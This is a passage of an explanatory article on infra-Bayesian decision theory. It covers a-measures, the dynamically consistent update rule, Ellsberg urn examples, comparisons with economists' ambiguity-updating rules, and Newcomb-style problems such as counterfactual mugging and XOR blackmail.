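That rule became central when the theory moved from prediction to action. Appel and Kosoy, posting as Diffractor and Vanessa, launched infra-Bayesianism in August 2020 with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Appel had planned a short summary of Kosoy's posts on incomplete models, but the mathematics did not work out as expected, and the project took five months. They acknowledged that the new theory builds on imprecise probability, which covers reasoning with sets of distributions in general. They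 also found that they could not update a set of environments in a dynamically consistent way, the same problem economists had met with full Bayesian updating.

Kosoy recalled on the AXRP podcast having read little about imprecise probability when the idea for infra-Bayesianism came, and having probably heard of it only vaguely. Kosoy described the main novelty as the connection between imprecise probability and reinforcement learning theory. Gilboa and Schmeidler had already published an equivalent of the infra-Bayesian update rule in 1993, as Kosoy later acknowledged.

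Later work explicitly acknowledges this influence. Kosoy's 2024 thesis presents Ellsberg's two urns as an objection to Bayesian decision theory and mentions Gilboa and Schmeidler's phrase "non-unique prior" as another name for a credal set. The series that begins with Gelb's post later cites Knight's book and Ellsberg's 1961 paper. Kosoy and Pathak refer to the axioms behind the maxmin rule. They credit the philosopher Isaac Levi with the term "credal set" and the statistician Peter Walley with a general theory of imprecise probability.

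Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) also cite Levi and Walley in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, but stress that infra-Bayesianism is more than a direct application of credal sets. An infra-Bayesian agent's beliefs consist of a-measures, each of which is a scaled probability distribution plus an offset that lets the agent track its off-branch payoff.

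## How does an infra-Bayesian agent choose and update?

An infra-Bayesian agent uses the maxmin rule to choose a policy, which specifies an action for every situation the agent might reach. Its update rule is designed to keep that policy optimal when information arrives. To do this, the agent considers its off-branch payoff, so it gives up consequentialism.

### Hypotheses about policies

In reinforcement learning, a hypothesis is normally a single environment. It gives the probability of each observation after any sequence of past actions and observations, called a history. An environment and a policy together determine one probability distribution over complete histories.

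An infra-Bayesian hypothesis Λ maps each policy π to a credal set Λ(π) of such distributions. If *u* is the agent's utility over complete histories, the policy is worth

V(π) = min over *P* ∈ Λ(π) of E[*u*], with the expectation taken under *P*,

and the agent picks the policy with the highest V. Diffractor and Vanessa use the name Murphy for whatever selects the worst case. They consider only deterministic policies, so an agent that wants to act randomly must choose to consult a random number generator, which is itself part of the environment and may be biased or predictable.

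In the urn with an announcement, a history consists of the announcement, the agent's bet if the ball is not yellow, and the colour of the ball. The agent has two policies, which are to bet on black or to bet on red if it hears "not yellow". The bet doesn't affect the draw, so the possible mixtures of balls are the same under both policies. Each policy is therefore worth the same as the corresponding bet in the original Ellsberg problem, and the agent plans to bet on black if yellow pays nothing and on red if yellow pays $10.

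A plain set of environments would contain redundant information. Suppose an agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and considers two environments, one that always produces outcome 0 and one that always produces outcome 1. Add a third environment, in which the outcome always matches the action. Whichever action the agent takes, the new environment behaves like one of the other two, so adding it can't change any policy's worst case. Both collections give the same map from policies to credal sets, so under that representation they are the same hypothesis.

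Because the map takes a whole policy as its input, it can also describe an environment that responds to what the agent would do, such as one containing the predictor Omega. Diffractor and Vanessa use the Nirvana trick to translate many such hypotheses back into ordinary environments. They include one environment for each policy, with that policy built in as the prediction. An agent that ever acts against the prediction receives an extremely high reward, so an environment with a wrong prediction is never the worst case. The basic version needs repair, and one of the repairs covers only a narrower class of problems.

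### Combining hypotheses with and without weights

An agent with several hypotheses can combine them in two ways, which Aryal and colleagues call classical and Knightian mixtures. A classical mixture gives each hypothesis a weight, and the value of a policy is the weighted average of its values under the hypotheses. A Knightian mixture is the union of the hypotheses' credal sets, with no weights, so the value of a policy is its lowest value under any of the hypotheses.

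Suppose one hypothesis is that the 120-ball urn holds 30 red balls and another is that it holds 50. In a classical mixture with equal weights, the red bet is worth

½ × 1/4 + ½ × 5/12 = 1/3,

the same as the black bet. The agent is an ordinary Bayesian who expects 40 red balls, and it is indifferent within each of Ellsberg's pairs. In a Knightian mixture the red bet is worth only 1/4, and the agent makes Ellsberg's choices. The union contains only two distributions, whereas the credal set *C* also contains everything between them. This makes no difference to the agent's choices, because the expected utility of a bet changes in a straight line with the number of red balls and is therefore always lowest at one end.

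The agent can also nest the two kinds of mixture. For example, it might give weight ½ to the Knightian mixture and ½ to the hypothesis that red and yellow are evenly split, which makes the red bet worth ½ × 1/4 + ½ × 1/3 = 7/24. The worst case can vary within a hypothesis, but the weights on the hypotheses stay fixed. An infra-Bayesian prior is a classical mixture of this kind, and the agent has to judge which of its uncertainties deserve weights.

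### A-measures and infradistributions

Full Bayesian updating discards two facts about each distribution in a credal set: how probable it made the news, and how much the agent's plan would have earned under it had the news been different. An a-measure has room for both. It consists of a probability distribution *P*, a scale *k* and an offset *b*, with neither number negative, and it gives a payoff function *f* the value

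*a*(*f*) = *k* E[*f*] + *b*.

The expectation is under *P*, and *f* assigns each history a utility between 0 and 1. An ordinary probability distribution is an a-measure with *k* = 1 and *b* = 0.

An infradistribution *H* is a set of a-measures, and it values a payoff function by the worst of them:

*H*(*f*) = min over *a* ∈ *H* of *a*(*f*).

The set must meet several conditions:

- It is non-empty, closed and convex.
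- It contains everything that could be added without changing *H*(*f*) for any *f*. Two sets that always give the same values therefore count as one infradistribution.
- *H*(*f*) varies continuously with *f*.
- A payoff of 0 everywhere is worth 0, and a payoff of 1 everywhere is worth 1. The lowest offset in the set is therefore 0, and the lowest value of *k* + *b* is 1.

Diffractor and Vanessa also allow measures with negative parts because this makes the second condition simpler to state. These measures appear only in intermediate mathematical steps, and the agent never needs them to find a worst case.

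We can also define an infradistribution without sets, as a rule *H* that assigns a value to every payoff function. *H* is continuous, concave and normalised as above, and it never gives a lower value to a function with higher payoffs. Concavity means that a mixture of two payoff functions is worth at least the average of their values, so hedging can help but never hurts. A probability distribution is the special case in which the mixture is worth exactly the average.

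Some of the economists' models fit this form directly. A credal set is an infradistribution whose non-redundant a-measures all have *k* = 1 and *b* = 0. Variational preferences keep *k* = 1 and use the penalty *c*(*P*) as the offset. If *k* also varies, the infra-Bayesian agent can use it to record how well each distribution predicted what it has seen.

### The update

Suppose the agent learns that event *L* has happened. Let *g* be the payoff function for the histories outside *L*, which are now impossible. The agent updates in three steps:

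1. For each a-measure, it keeps only the part of the measure *kP* that lies inside *L*. The new scale is *k* times the probability that *P* gave to *L*.
2. It adds to the offset *b* what the a-measure expected to earn outside *L*, which is *k* times the expectation of *g* over those histories.
3. It renormalises the whole set, by subtracting one constant from every value and dividing by another, so that a payoff of 0 on *L* is again worth 0 and a payoff of 1 is again worth 1.

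Write [*f*, *g*] for the function that pays *f* on *L* and *g* elsewhere. The updated value of *f* is then

*H*(*f* given *L*) = (*H*[*f*, *g*] − *H*[0, *g*]) / (*H*[1, *g*] − *H*[0, *g*]).

Subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number never changes a ranking, so the agent now ranks *f* above *f*′ exactly when it previously ranked [*f*, *g*] above [*f*′, *g*]. If *g* is the utility that the agent's chosen policy yields outside *L*, then [*f*, *g*] and [*f*′, *g*] are complete plans that differ only inside *L*. A policy that was the best plan beforehand is therefore still the best one to carry out, which makes the agent dynamically consistent. Aryal and colleagues take *g* to be the agent's ordinary utility over whole histories, so its expectation outside *L* is what the agent's own policy would have yielded there.

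When *H* is a single probability distribution *P*, the update reduces to Bayes' rule. Let *c* be the amount that *P* expected to earn outside *L*. The formula becomes

(P(*L*) E[*f* | *L*] + *c* − *c*) / (P(*L*) + *c* − *c*) = E[*f* | *L*].

A Bayesian can ignore the off-branch payoff because it cancels. With several a-measures it doesn't cancel, because each has its own *c* but the agent subtracts the same constant from all of them.

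The denominator, *H*[1, *g*] − *H*[0, *g*], replaces the probability of *L*. It measures how much the agent's worst case can depend on what happens inside *L*. If it is zero, nothing the agent does after learning *L* can improve its worst case, and the update is undefined, as Bayes' rule is for an event with probability zero.

The agent updates a classical mixture by updating each hypothesis separately and multiplying the hypothesis's weight by the denominator from its update. A hypothesis under which the agent's actions no longer matter gets a weight of zero, so it can't paralyse an agent that has other hypotheses. Updating on two facts in a row with the same *g* has the same effect as updating on both at once, so the agent's final beliefs don't depend on the order in which it learns them. The order can matter when an agent discards distributions that predicted badly.

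### The urn after "not yellow"

Let *y* be the utility that yellow pays, with $10 again worth 1. The agent has heard "not yellow". For the distribution in *C* that gives red probability *a*, the restricted measure puts 1/3 on black and *a* on red, and the offset is (2/3 − *a*)*y*. Before renormalisation, the two bets are worth

black: min over *a* of [1/3 + (2/3 − *a*)*y*],

red: min over *a* of [*a* + (2/3 − *a*)*y*].

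Aryal and colleagues note that an agent needs to store only the corners of its set, because the first two steps of the update turn straight lines into straight lines and so create no new corners. For this urn, two a-measures are enough.

| Payoff on yellow | Red balls | Measure on black | Measure on red | Offset | Value of black | Value of red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 30 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
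| $0 | 50 | 1/3 | 5/12 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| $10 | 30 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 5/12 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| $10 | 50 | 1/3 | 5/12 | 1/4 | 7/12 | 2/3 |

If yellow pays nothing, the worst cases are 1/3 for black and 1/4 for red, so the agent bets on black. If yellow pays $10, the worst cases are 7/12 for black and 2/3 for red, so it bets on red. In both versions it makes the bet it planned, and the values match those it calculated before the announcement. It won't pay to move its bet from red to black, unlike the agent that lost 20 cents, and it has no reason to avoid the announcement.

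The agent bets on red because of the offset. With 30 red balls, that bet does badly now, but fewer red balls means more yellow ones, and the offset includes the $10 that those would have paid. For amounts in between, the agent bets on black if yellow pays less than $5 and on red if it pays more.

With this update, the agent still follows its plan when Hanany and Klibanoff add a third option to the menu, one that gives 19/36 if the ball is black or red. After renormalisation, black is worth 4/7 when yellow pays nothing, and red is worth 5/9 when yellow pays $10, both more than 19/36. Hanany and Klibanoff's ambiguity-maximising rule changes the agent's beliefs when this option appears, whereas the infra-Bayesian update does not depend on the menu.

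The agent's ambiguity no longer affects how it chooses between bets on black and red. When yellow pays nothing, the a-measure with 30 red balls gives the lowest value to every such bet, so the other a-measure doesn't matter. When yellow pays $10, the same is true of the a-measure with 50 red balls. The agent therefore acts like an ordinary expected utility maximiser, with a probability of 4/7 for black in the first version and 4/9 in the second, although it has heard the same announcement in both.

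Off-branch payoffs can even affect the weight the agent gives a hypothesis. Suppose it starts with weight ½ on *C* and ½ on an even split of red and yellow. For the even split, the denominator is the probability of "not yellow", 2/3. For *C*, it is 7/12 if yellow pays nothing, which lowers the weight on *C* to 7/15, and 3/4 if yellow pays $10, which raises the weight to 9/17. The prize on yellow therefore determines whether "not yellow" is evidence for or against *C*, which a Bayesian would find very odd.

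The same bookkeeping handles dilation. In the earlier example, an agent values a $10 bet on heads at $5, learns whether the coin agrees with an unrelated event of unknown probability *q*, and then sells the bet for $4. If an infra-Bayesian agent plans to keep the bet and hears "agree", keeping it is worth $10 × *q*/2 on this branch, and the offset from the "disagree" branch is $10 × (1 − *q*)/2. These add up to $5 for every *q*. Selling brings in ½ × $4 = $2 on this branch plus the same offset. If *q* can be as high as 0.9, the offset can be as low as 50 cents, so selling is worth only $2.50 in the worst case and the agent keeps the bet.

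### COPY and REVERSE HEADS

Diffractor and Vanessa introduced the offset with an example. The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In an environment called COPY, it earns 1 if its answer matches the coin and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands tails, it earns 0.5 whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has no weights for the two environments.

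| Says on heads | Says on tails | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | Tails | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Heads | Tails | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Heads | Heads | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tails | Heads | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best policy is to always say "tails". Suppose the coin then lands heads. Both environments gave this a probability of one half, so full Bayesian updating keeps both, and each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. The agent is now indifferent between the answers, although its plan favoured "tails".

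The infra-Bayesian agent adds what it would have earned if the coin had landed tails, which is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" now gives 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, and saying "tails" gives 0.5 and 0.75. The agent picks the answer with the higher worst case, so it says "tails".

The agent needs to know its own policy to calculate these offsets. If it had mistakenly committed to saying "heads" when the coin lands tails, the offsets would be 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" would then have a worst case of 0.25 and saying "tails" a worst case of 0, so the agent would switch to "heads". The update gives the best continuation given the agent's policy on the other branch, even if that policy is bad.

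### The economists' version of the rule

The earlier rule that Kosoy acknowledges as equivalent comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1991), which appeared in a journal in 1993. But Hanany and Klibanoff list the 1993 rules among those that make agents abandon their plans, which a rule equivalent to a dynamically consistent one should not do.

*A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002) clearly describes this family of rules. Each rule fixes an act *h*. After learning *L*, the agent prefers *f* to *f*′ if it previously preferred "*f* on *L* and *h* elsewhere" to "*f*′ on *L* and *h* elsewhere". Under Savage's sure-thing principle, every *h* gives the same answer, but for an ambiguity-averse agent the choice of *h* matters. The rule is the infra-Bayesian ranking with *h* in place of *g*, so Kosoy is right about the formula.

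The difference is where *h* comes from. In the 1993 paper, the update rule fixes *h*, which is the same for every decision, regardless of the payoff the agent's plan would have given. As Pires notes, Gilboa and Schmeidler require the updated preferences to depend only on outcomes inside *L*. No dynamically consistent agent with Ellsberg's preferences can satisfy this requirement, which is called consequentialism.

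Gilboa and Schmeidler also wanted the agent to stay within the same model after updating. Horie (2007), in *A General Update Rule for Convex Capacities*, reports their proof that if preferences follow Choquet expected utility both before and after the news, *h* can yield only the best and worst possible outcomes. Wang (2003), in *Conditional preferences and updating*, summarises the result as requiring the unrealised event to yield either the highest or the lowest payoff. Horie's statement is slightly broader, since it lets *h* yield the best outcome in some excluded states and the worst in others. This makes no difference for the urn, because yellow is the only excluded state.

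The urn's credal set fits the Choquet model as well as the maxmin model, so we can compare the rules directly.

| Payoff assumed on yellow | Resulting rule | Black after "not yellow" | Red after "not yellow" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worst, $0 | Horie's "naive Bayesian" rule | 4/7 | 3/7 | Always black |
| The best, $10 | Maximum likelihood | 4/9 | 5/9 | Always red |
| Whatever the bet itself is worth | Full Bayesian | 4/9 | 3/7 | Always black |
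| What the plan pays | Infra-Bayesian | 4/7 or 4/9 | 3/7 or 5/9 | As planned |

Gilboa and Schmeidler defend assuming the best outcome in the excluded states as suitably pessimistic. In Pires's words, this assumption "reflects disappointment" that *L* occurred, because the agent imagines that it has just missed the top prize. Full Bayesian updating doesn't belong to the 1993 family of fixed acts, because the payoff it assumes varies with the bet. Pires's central axiom says that if the agent is indifferent between *f* and a sure payoff after learning *L*, then beforehand it was also indifferent between that sure payoff and a bet that gives *f* on *L* and the sure payoff elsewhere. Horie covers all three rules with a single formula, which sorts the excluded states into those assumed to pay the worst outcome, the best outcome, and the value of the bet.

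The 1993 rules fail in the two standard versions of the urn because they assume the same payoff in both. The table shows that the restriction to extreme outcomes isn't the cause. The plan pays the worst outcome on yellow in one version and the best in the other, and the 1993 theorem allows both. An agent that could switch between them would keep both plans.

Economists had also considered taking *h* from the agent's own plan. Hanany and Klibanoff describe a 1992 rule by Mark Machina and David Schmeidler that compares acts after giving each one the chosen act's payoffs outside *L*. This is exactly the infra-Bayesian ranking. Hanany and Klibanoff reject it because they want an agent that follows the maxmin rule before the news to follow it afterwards too, with a credal set on what is still possible. They prove that no such agent can preserve its whole ranking of the acts that agree with its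 plan outside *L*. It may even come to prefer one of these acts to its plan, although it previously considered that act no better.

The extreme outcomes matter here. In one of Hanany and Klibanoff's examples, yellow pays $1 and the agent holds an act that pays $5 on black and $3 on red. If utility is proportional to money, this act and three alternatives are equally good before the announcement.

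| Black | Red | Yellow | Value before | Value after "not yellow", credal set | Value after "not yellow", infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $3 | $1 | $2.83 | $4.14 | $4.31 |
| $4.25 | $4 | $1 | $2.83 | $4.14 | $4.31 |
| $5.75 | $2 | $1 | $2.83 | $4.14 | $4.31 |
| $7.75 | $0 | $1 | $2.83 | $4.43 | $4.31 |

All four acts pay more on black than on red, so an agent with a credal set would judge each of them by the lowest probability of black in the set. Whatever that probability is, the agent prefers another act to the one it holds. It prefers the $4.25 act if the probability is below 4/7, the $5.75 act if it is above 4/7, and the $7.75 act if it is exactly 4/7, as in the fifth column. The four acts remain tied in the infra-Bayesian column, which uses a top prize of $10 to set the scale.

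A-measures succeed because they allow any payoff on yellow between the worst and the best, and their offsets preserve the comparison with yellow that a credal set on black and red loses. The equivalence therefore holds for the formula when *h* can be chosen freely, while the charge of inconsistency applies to the rules that fix *h* in advance. This does not settle whether a rational agent should let its choice depend on *h* at all.

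In exchange, the infra-Bayesian agent no longer fits the maxmin model after it updates. Epstein and Le Breton's result, which rules out Ellsberg's choices, assumes the 1992 rule and all of Savage's postulates except the sure-thing principle, both before and after the news. The agent must therefore violate one of those other postulates, and the urn example shows which one.

Suppose yellow pays $5 and the agent hears "not yellow". If a correct bet pays $10 and a wrong one $5, the agent prefers to bet on black. If a correct bet pays $5 and a wrong one nothing, it prefers to bet on red. This switch violates Savage's requirement that the size of the prizes should not affect which event a person would rather bet on, a requirement that both the maxmin and the Choquet models satisfy. The switch makes sense if each bet is treated as a complete plan that includes the payoff on yellow. The black bet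 with the larger prizes and the red bet with the smaller prizes both pay $5 on red and on yellow, so each time the agent picks the bet that doesn't depend on the unknown mixture of those two colours. But an observer who saw only the bets after the announcement could not tell which colour the agent considers more likely.

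## Should a choice depend on outcomes that can no longer happen?

After hearing "not yellow", the infra-Bayesian agent bets on red only if a yellow ball would have paid enough, even though it knows it can no longer win that prize. Some economists consider this plainly irrational, but many alignment researchers want agents to choose this way.

### The sunk-cost objection

Al-Najjar and Weinstein add an investment to the 120-ball urn. Before the draw, the agent can pay *S* dollars to receive $10 instead of nothing if the ball is yellow. The agent then learns whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, bets on black or red as before. Suppose that utility is proportional to money, *S* is 3 and the agent has the usual credal set *C*.

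| Plan | Black drawn | Red drawn | Yellow drawn | Maxmin value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the money, bet on black | $10 | $0 | $0 | $3.33 |
| Keep the money, bet on red | $0 | $10 | $0 | $2.50 |
| Invest, bet on black | $7 | −$3 | $7 | $2.83 |
| Invest, bet on red | −$3 | $7 | $7 | $3.67 |

The agent invests and plans to bet on red. If the price rises above $3.33, it keeps its money and plans to bet on black. This threshold is the same for any range for the number of red balls, because both plans it compares have known odds.

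If the ball is not yellow, the investment has lowered both remaining payoffs by $3, and the agent can't recover that money by betting on either colour. Yet a dynamically consistent agent bets on red if it has invested and on black if it hasn't. Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider this embarrassing, since ignoring sunk costs is one of the most basic lessons in economics. Their argument assumes that subtracting the same amount from every payoff leaves the agent's rankings unchanged, as it does under the maxmin rule. Without that assumption, the cost could change the agent's choice directly.

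Siniscalchi replies that the cost has no effect on the later bet. If investing were free and we placed the agent in one branch or the other, it would make the same two bets. The price only determines which branch the agent enters, and the bet depends on the yellow prize that the money bought. He is right, but the objection remains, because the agent can't recover the yellow prize either. Al-Najjar and Weinstein would ask, "Why let a state irrelevant to your present situation affect your decision?"

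Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object to how the agent's beliefs change. Savage's theory separates beliefs from tastes, and new information changes only the beliefs. As the game theorist Robert Aumann put it, people can ask an expert for probabilities but not for their own tastes. They therefore want updating to be fact-based, which in practice means that it must satisfy consequentialism.

Hanany and Klibanoff's rules fail this test. Suppose the agent initially allows for anything from 0 to 80 red balls. If it has invested $3 and is then told "not yellow", it must discard every distribution with fewer than 20 red balls to keep to its plan, so its probability of red ranges from 1/3 to 2/3. If it hasn't invested, the same announcement leaves a range from 0 to 2/3.

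The infra-Bayesian update also fails the test, because it takes the agent's utility outside the observed event as an input. It records facts and tastes separately, since only the offset depends on the yellow prize, so the agent doesn't throw away evidence to protect its plan. But the test concerns the agent's choices, which also depend on the offset.

The infra-Bayesian agent does even worse with Siniscalchi's 90-ball urn, which has 30 black balls and at most 30 red ones. Under Hanany and Klibanoff's rule, the prize for yellow determined whether the agent perceived any ambiguity. The infra-Bayesian agent acts as if it had definite odds whether or not yellow pays, but the prize changes those odds greatly. If yellow pays nothing, the worst case for every bet is an urn without red balls, so the agent acts as if the ball is certainly black and places no value on a $10 bet on red. If yellow pays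 $10, the worst case is 30 red balls, and the agent treats black and red as equally likely.

Siniscalchi considers letting a choice depend on outcomes that can no longer happen a serious drawback of maintaining dynamic consistency, but not a logical error. Someone who gives up consequentialism does so to let the rest of the decision problem affect later preferences.

### Risks already borne

In 1989, the economist Mark Machina defended letting choices with known odds depend on outcomes that can no longer happen. He described consequentialism as "snipping" the decision tree at the current choice and throwing the rest away. An agent whose preferences violate expected utility may have a reason not to snip the tree, because a risk it has already borne can affect how it values the outcomes that are still possible.

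The clearest example involves fairness. Bradley and Stefánsson's *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* discusses a case from the economist Peter Diamond, in which someone must give a good to either Robbie or Bobbie. Both deserve it equally, and many people would rather toss a coin than pick one of them. Suppose the coin favours Bobbie. If the decision-maker ignores the toss, the problem looks the same as before, so tossing again seems better than giving Bobbie the good, and the same would be true after every toss. The obvious reason to stop is that Robbie has already had a fair chance, but that reason depends on an outcome that can no longer happen, namely the coin favouring Robbie.

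Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that people value chances in themselves, and that a 50% chance of a good can be worth more than half as much as the good. This would explain why people prefer to divide chances equally between Robbie and Bobbie, and why they prefer a known 50% chance of winning to one that could be anything from 0 to 1. In the urn example with a $10 prize on yellow, betting on red gives the whole plan a known two-in-three chance of winning, while switching to black leaves the plan's overall chance unknown.

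Bradley and Stefánsson argue only that such attitudes are permissible. The case for them seems stronger in the fairness example than in the urn example. Robbie could complain if he had not had an earlier chance, but nobody could make a similar complaint about the yellow prize.

Edward McClennen's case for resolute choice is more practical. If yellow pays $10, a resolute agent loses nothing by hearing the announcement, whereas a sophisticated agent would pay to avoid it. The resolute agent does better by the standard both agents used at the start, but a critic can ask why that standard should still apply after the announcement of "not yellow". According to Bradley and Stefánsson, most decision theorists think rationality requires sophisticated choice.

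### Counterfactual mugging

In updateless decision theory, an agent should find the policy that was best before it observed anything, and then do what that policy prescribes. Its choice can therefore depend on outcomes that its observations have since ruled out. Diffractor and Vanessa presented infra-Bayesianism as leading naturally to an implementation of this theory.

Updateless agents differ most clearly from others in counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, the two policies are worth

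pay: ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950,

refuse: ½ × $0 + ½ × $0 = $0.

If the coin lands heads, paying costs the agent $100 and brings nothing in return. An updateless agent still pays, but causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, recommends refusing. Evidential decision theory, which treats the action as evidence about the world, also recommends refusing, because the agent already knows how the coin landed.

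The infra-Bayesian agent pays too, because it includes the off-branch payoff. If its policy is to pay, the heads branch contributes −$50 and the offset from the tails branch is $5,000, for a total of $4,950. If its policy is to refuse, both numbers are zero.

This example involves no ambiguity, since the coin is fair and the predictor is perfect. An expected utility maximiser that updates by Bayes' rule would also abandon its plan here, although such agents are dynamically consistent in ordinary problems. The usual proof of this consistency assumes that a choice made on one branch does not affect the outcomes on other branches, and the predictor violates that assumption.

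A Bayesian can therefore solve counterfactual mugging without a credal set by choosing a whole policy in advance. A commenter under *Infra-Bayesianism distillation* asked why not just combine Bayesianism with updateless decision theory, and a reply gave realizability as the main reason. The infra-Bayesian approach is more distinctive in how it represents predictors and learns about them.

### The Nirvana trick and pseudocausality

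In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box A holds $1,000, and an opaque box B holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent takes either box B alone or both boxes. A perfect predictor, Omega, has filled box B only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

A simple worst-case rule handles this badly. If the agent treats Omega's prediction as an unknown fact, taking only box B could yield nothing, while taking both boxes yields at least $1,000, so it takes both. With the Nirvana trick, the agent gets an extremely high reward for contradicting the prediction, so taking only box B and finding it empty is no longer the worst case. The worst cases are now $1 million for taking only box B and $1,000 for taking both, so the agent takes only box B.

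*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, part five of the *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* series that Gelb's post opens, gets the same effect without an imaginary reward. Its hypotheses use contributions, which are like probability distributions but may add up to less than one. The missing probability represents a logical contradiction. When the agent acts against the prediction, that branch of the hypothesis stops and adds nothing to the expected loss.

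The agent minimises its highest expected loss. Losses run from 0 to 1, so a contradiction counts as a perfect result. If utility is one minus the loss, the missing probability becomes an offset, like the one in an a-measure.

The model treats the prediction as completely ambiguous at the start of each round. To judge a policy, the agent calculates its expected loss under each possible prediction and takes the highest. The series also applies this method to XOR blackmail, in which a house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost $1 million. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict the agent, sends a letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

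- There are no termites, and the agent will pay $1,000.
- There are termites, and the agent will not pay.

An agent that would pay gets the letter 99% of the time and loses an average of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1 million = $10,990. An agent that would refuse loses $10,000 on average. An agent that follows evidential decision theory pays once the letter arrives, because payment is evidence that there are no termites, even though paying doesn't prevent them.

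The table shows how far each policy's expected result falls short of the best result possible with a correct prediction, with losses converted into dollars. In Transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes, and Omega fills box B only if it predicts that the agent would take only box B on seeing it full. Both policies listed for this problem take both boxes if box B is empty.

| Problem | Policy | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong | Worst case |
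|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take box B only | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | $999,000 | $0 | $999,000 |
| XOR blackmail | Pay | $10,990 | $0 | $10,990 |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay | $5,050 | $5,000 | $5,050 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Transparent Newcomb | Take B only if it is full | $0 | $999,000 | $999,000 |
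| Transparent Newcomb | Always take both | $999,000 | $0 | $999,000 |

In counterfactual mugging, for example, the predictor may wrongly expect a paying agent to refuse. After heads, the agent pays and contradicts the prediction, which counts as no loss. After tails, it doesn't receive the $10,000, so its average shortfall is $5,000. This is slightly less than its $5,050 shortfall when the prediction is correct, so the possibility of error doesn't change the agent's choice.

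The agent therefore takes only box B in Newcomb's problem, refuses to pay in XOR blackmail, and pays in counterfactual mugging. Each is the best policy for its problem. Causal decision theory gives the best policy only in XOR blackmail, and evidential decision theory gives it only in Newcomb's problem.

The method fails in transparent Newcomb, where the two policies tie. If Omega wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes, it leaves box B empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so it can't prove Omega wrong.

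Pseudocausality rules out such cases. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that any policy is also optimal whenever everything that could happen under it is consistent with following π*. In transparent Newcomb, an agent that always takes both boxes finds box B empty and leaves with $1,000. An agent following the optimal policy would also take both boxes if box B were empty. Everything that happens to the two-boxing agent is therefore consistent with the optimal policy, yet it earns $999,000 less, so the problem is not pseudocausal.

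Adding a little noise makes the problem pseudocausal again. Suppose that Omega fills box B by mistake in 1% of the rounds in which it expects the agent to take both boxes. If Omega wrongly expected this in every round, an agent that takes only box B when it is full would have a 1% chance per round of contradicting the prediction, and a 99.3% chance of doing so at least once in 500 rounds. A single round is too few for the better policy to win under the worst-case rule, but it does win when there are enough rounds. More generally, the series states a theorem that, in repeated pseudocausal problems, policies that are optimal for the infra-Bayesian model in the long run are also optimal for the original problem.

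Functional decision theory, a relative of updateless decision theory, gives the best answer in all of these problems, including the noise-free transparent one. The series describes infra-Bayesian decision theory as an approximation to functional decision theory, with the advantage that a learning agent can run the approximation as code.

### Different situations or different standards?

The two fields disagree largely because they have different situations in mind. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that ambiguity aversion is rational when an opponent can manipulate the odds, and that a player may rationally commit to an action to influence an opponent. They think Ellsberg's respondents misapply habits learned in such situations to an urn that nobody can manipulate. Siniscalchi doubts that so many participants, across countries and age groups, are making this mistake. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's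 exception for opponents covers many of the cases that agent theorists care about, in which a predictor responds to the agent's policy. The outcomes on other branches then depend on what the agent would do on this one.

Even with a predictor, people can agree that an agent may bind itself before the coin toss and still disagree about whether it is rational for an unbound agent to pay after heads. Under updateless decision theory, the unbound agent should pay. This disagreement matters less to someone designing an agent, because the designer chooses the policy before the toss and can build an agent that will pay.

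The agent's choice can't affect how many balls in the urn are yellow, however, so the predictor doesn't justify the bet on red. The infra-Bayesian update still treats the urn the same way, because it preserves the guarantee the agent's policy had at the start. With a $10 prize on yellow, sticking to red keeps the known two-in-three chance of winning, whereas switching to black could lower it to seven in twelve.

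A designer who wants a guarantee for the whole policy has a good reason to prefer the agent that sticks to red. Someone who first faces the choice after the announcement has no earlier plan to protect, and so has much less reason to care about the yellow prize. In the urn example, the two fields disagree about whether a rational agent should judge a choice from the start of the plan or from the present.

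Agents that judge from the start also have more to keep track of. Storing the offset takes only one number per a-measure, but to calculate it, the agent must know what it would have done, and what would have followed, in every case that its observation ruled out. After 20 yes-or-no observations, a Bayesian can usually ignore all but one of the more than a million possible sequences of answers.

Predictors make the calculation even harder. In the urn example, the payoff on yellow is the same whichever colour the agent bets on, so one set of offsets is enough to compare both bets. In counterfactual mugging, the offset is $5,000 if the agent pays and zero if it refuses, so the agent has to calculate a separate offset for each policy it considers.

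## What does planning for the worst case cost an agent?

An agent that plans for the worst case gives up reward whenever something better happens. The loss depends on which possibilities it guards against and how often they occur. Aryal and colleagues measured this loss in 2026 by comparing the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent with Bayesian agents on small problems.

### Two experiments with slot machines

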